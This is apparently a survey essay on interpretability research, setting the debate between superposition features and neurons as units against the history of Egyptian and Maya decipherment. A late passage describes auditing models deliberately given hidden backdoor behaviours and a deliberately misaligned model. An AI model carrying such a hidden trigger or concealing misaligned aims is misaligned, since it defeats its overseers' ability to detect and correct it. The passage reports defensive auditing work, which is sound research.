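Hewitt found these vectors by optimising for exactly this behaviour, so a defender of the hypothesis can reply that a network never produces them in normal use. Hewitt answers that nobody has defined what makes a vector natural, and that optimised vectors steer better than the usual kinds. He also accepts that some directions may be linear. His experiments are good evidence that researchers cannot assume linearity wherever it is convenient, but weaker evidence about how a network represents things when nobody is interfering with it.

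### The return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on neurons by mistake. He was criticising his own earlier work. In 2019 he and Olah had found a group of connected neurons in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought this was a way of storing the car feature for later neurons to unpack. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

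Cammarata also blames the design of InceptionV1 for the incoherent neurons in its last layer. When he trained a version with a more modern design but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Single neurons in the small versions covered many kinds of car, while the large versions had different neurons for particular cars. If superposition were the explanation, the small versions should have combined unrelated things in single neurons.

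His evidence for language models is less complete. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations a rater includes and on what counts as one job.

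In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a later technical paper from the same company, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

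In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to a model's output. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that passes through the layers. If several features shared a neuron, it should add a little of each whenever it was active, but Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They also usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented something related to the fact.

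*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. This removed one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder.

Other researchers are unconvinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Both could be right even if Cammarata is, because researchers could label most neurons without knowing how they work together.

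The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token if error was allowed to rise by the same 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear label, explaining one prediction of the largest model would require reading a very long list of labels.

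The reply also found that Goodfire's figures looked better partly because they left out a group of neurons that is always active. With that group included, the same model has to keep about 12 percent of its active neurons, compared with 7.8 percent in Goodfire's test.

Each theory may also be partly right. Researchers have found neurons that respond to the same things in separately trained networks, and these become more selective as networks grow. The remaining neurons stay polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Egyptian and Maya writing both turned out to combine signs for words with signs for sounds. This is a reason not to assume that one kind of unit will explain everything, though it isn't evidence about networks.

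### Right labels with the wrong mechanism

A search found no authors who compare theories of neural networks with mistaken theories of scripts, so the comparison here is this report's own. Interpretability researchers usually draw other comparisons. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares their work with reverse engineering a compiled computer program. Davies and Khakzar's *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) compares it with psychology's turn in the 1960s from studying behaviour to studying mental representations. Researchers call the neurons that recur across networks "Rosetta neurons", but they seem to have borrowed only the name.

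Horapollo was right that the Egyptians wrote "son" with a goose, but he thought the reason was the bird's love for its young, not the sound of its name. The label of a neuron or autoencoder feature can be correct in the same limited way. It can accurately describe every passage that activates the neuron or feature without describing how the rest of the network uses that activation.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Someone looking for a shared idea would find none and call the neuron polysemantic. The automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. The Egyptian house sign similarly links "house" with "go out" by sound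 alone.

The neuron that responded to cats and cars may be another example. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. If he is right, researchers correctly listed what activated the neuron but drew the wrong conclusion, and their mistake helped persuade the field that neurons were the wrong unit.

The opposite danger is that a researcher determined to find one job for each neuron will always find one. Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related things. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This is plausible, and he supports it by watching neurons change during training. But Thompson could also connect almost any two uses of a Maya sign by a chain of associations. Someone who did not know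 which inputs belonged to which neuron should be able to tell a real chain from one the researcher made up by combining inputs at random.

### An inventory with no fixed size

The number of hieroglyphs depends on which differences between signs a scholar counts. The problem is worse for autoencoders, because the researcher chooses the number of features before training, and choosing a larger number tends to split one feature into several. Counting the features an autoencoder finds therefore cannot establish how many the network has.

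Some splitting is harmless, just as a catalogue of animals can correctly list either "dog" or every breed. Splitting becomes a problem when researchers treat one dictionary as the list of units the network itself uses. According to the theory of superposition, this list has more entries than the network has neurons, which assumes that the list exists.

A network has a fixed number of neurons, so the difficulty is in counting the jobs each one has. Cammarata's 90 percent depends on decisions like whether related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. The fairest approach is probably the one that works for an unread script, which is to count both strictly and loosely and rely only on conclusions that hold either way. inneratom-ai has promised a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

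### Successes that rival theories also predict

Thompson's reading of the fish glyph gave the right dates even though it was wrong, and the linear representation hypothesis could likewise be wrong despite its successes. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) credits the hypothesis with unifying word analogies, linear probes and sparse autoencoders. This is impressive, but a rival theory might have predicted the same results.

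The Golden Gate Bridge experiment steered a model by adding a direction to its activations, and the model's behaviour changed in the expected way. But a single neuron also adds a fixed direction to the running total, so someone who thinks that neurons are the basic units should expect steering to work too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that the directions neurons add steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The table shows which findings help to choose between the two theories.

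| Finding | If features are in superposition | If neurons are the units |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction steers a model | expected | expected |
| A linear probe can detect a concept | expected | expected |
| A rater in 2023 could make nothing of a typical neuron | expected | surprising, unless the tools or the model were to blame |
| A neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once | surprising | expected |

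By the same odds argument that applied to the Maya calendar, the first two findings should barely change a researcher's opinion, though for years they were among the main reasons for confidence in features.

The newer work on neurons needs the same scrutiny, because the 95 percent accuracy of Goodfire's descriptions was measured against random text. If a neuron is active only on a few specific subjects, the text that activates it is easy to tell apart from random text, and even a vague description would often be enough. A harder test would use passages on closely related subjects that don't activate the neuron. Goodfire's agents did pass a more demanding test, in which they used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

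Features can also become easier to interpret without explaining the data any better. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Murphy and others compared two sets of numerical representations of words. With the sparse set, people's precision on a test of interpretability rose from 46 to 92 percent, but the two sets predicted people's behaviour and brain scans about equally well.

The failure of one theory does not show that a rival is right. Mayanists treated Whorf's bad readings as proof that the glyphs were not phonetic. Similarly, if autoencoders turn out to be a dead end, that will not show that neurons are the right unit. Smith, replying to a comment on his 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, pointed out that a network could have features that people understand but that are not linear, or linear features that nobody can understand, or that both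 ideas could be "the wrong frame".

### Experiments that decipherers could not do

Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a network, switch neurons off or on, and try any input they like, whereas a decipherer cannot alter a glyph and watch how a Maya reader reacts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Kircher's translations predicted nothing, so they could never have met such a standard.

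Interventions can also mislead. Hewitt's direction had four effects, but anyone who tried it at only one strength would have taken it for a feature for negative writing. A researcher who claims to have found a feature should therefore test it at several strengths and in combination with others, which takes little work.

Researchers can also run controls. One is to train an autoencoder on a random network, which tests the labelling method much as the pranksters in the stories tested Kircher by giving him invented signs. The result, that the method partly failed, appeared in January 2025, less than a year and a half after Anthropic's 2023 paper, whereas nobody ran such a test on Kircher's method while he was alive.

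Researchers can even build a network whose hidden behaviour they already know. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor that a particular input sets off. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. Anthropic researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had built a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. Automated auditors with this tool did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data.

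These tests are much better than anything Thompson's critics had. But a behaviour that someone planted is probably simpler than one that developed by itself, so a method could pass the tests and still miss what matters in an ordinary model. The neurons in the second post also did worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, though better than a keyword search.

Corrections have also come faster in neural network research. Scholars had argued for four centuries about the question Champollion was working on. Cammarata's essay appeared three years after Anthropic's paper, and replies with new measurements followed within weeks. A pessimist could see this as a sign that the field never settles anything. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that researchers have greeted one finding after another with excitement and that none has held up over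 time.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that Anthropic's team had turned from its long-term aim of breaking networks down into interpretable components to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. He gives practical reasons, such as the need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI models, and does not say that the old theory was wrong. Morley likewise left the unread glyphs alone because the dates were more rewarding, and what those glyphs recorded stayed an open question for decades. The risk of a similar delay in interpretability is smaller because other groups are now working on the basic unit.

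### No known language

Champollion could check his readings against Coptic, and Knorozov could check his against a colonial dictionary of Yucatec. Neither language depended on their theories, so a wrong sound value would usually have produced a word that did not exist. Researchers have no comparable reference for the features of a neural network. Klindt and colleagues note that because the true features are unknown, researchers instead judge an autoencoder by how interpretable its features are to people.

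The substitute favours features that match human ideas. If a network relied on a regularity that people have no word for, a rater would give that feature a low score, and a researcher might discard it as noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that when an AI outperforms the tools scientists have designed, it may represent something about the world that nobody knows yet. Such features would be the most valuable to find and the hardest to label. The field depends on the conjecture that people can understand what networks learn.

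Translating activations directly into sentences does not remove the difficulty. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* trained a model to describe an activation in words and then rebuild the activation from the description. A bad description should lead to a bad reconstruction, a check that Kircher lacked. The descriptions were often plausible, but they were mostly guesses about the surrounding text rather than the activation itself. A good guess can still pass the check, because the surrounding text determines much of the activation.

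Networks take in and produce text in known human languages. Shone and Dunlap relied on this when they interpreted neurons with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens let them see that a neuron added "John".

A method of this kind will work best on the parts of a network that are closest to words, so the finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts may hold only for concepts that the lens can show. Thomas Young was in a comparable position when he could read some Greek names in hieroglyphs. He assumed that the rest of the script worked differently, but the names turned out to be a good guide to all of it. We don't yet know whether the wordlike parts of a network are a good guide to the rest.
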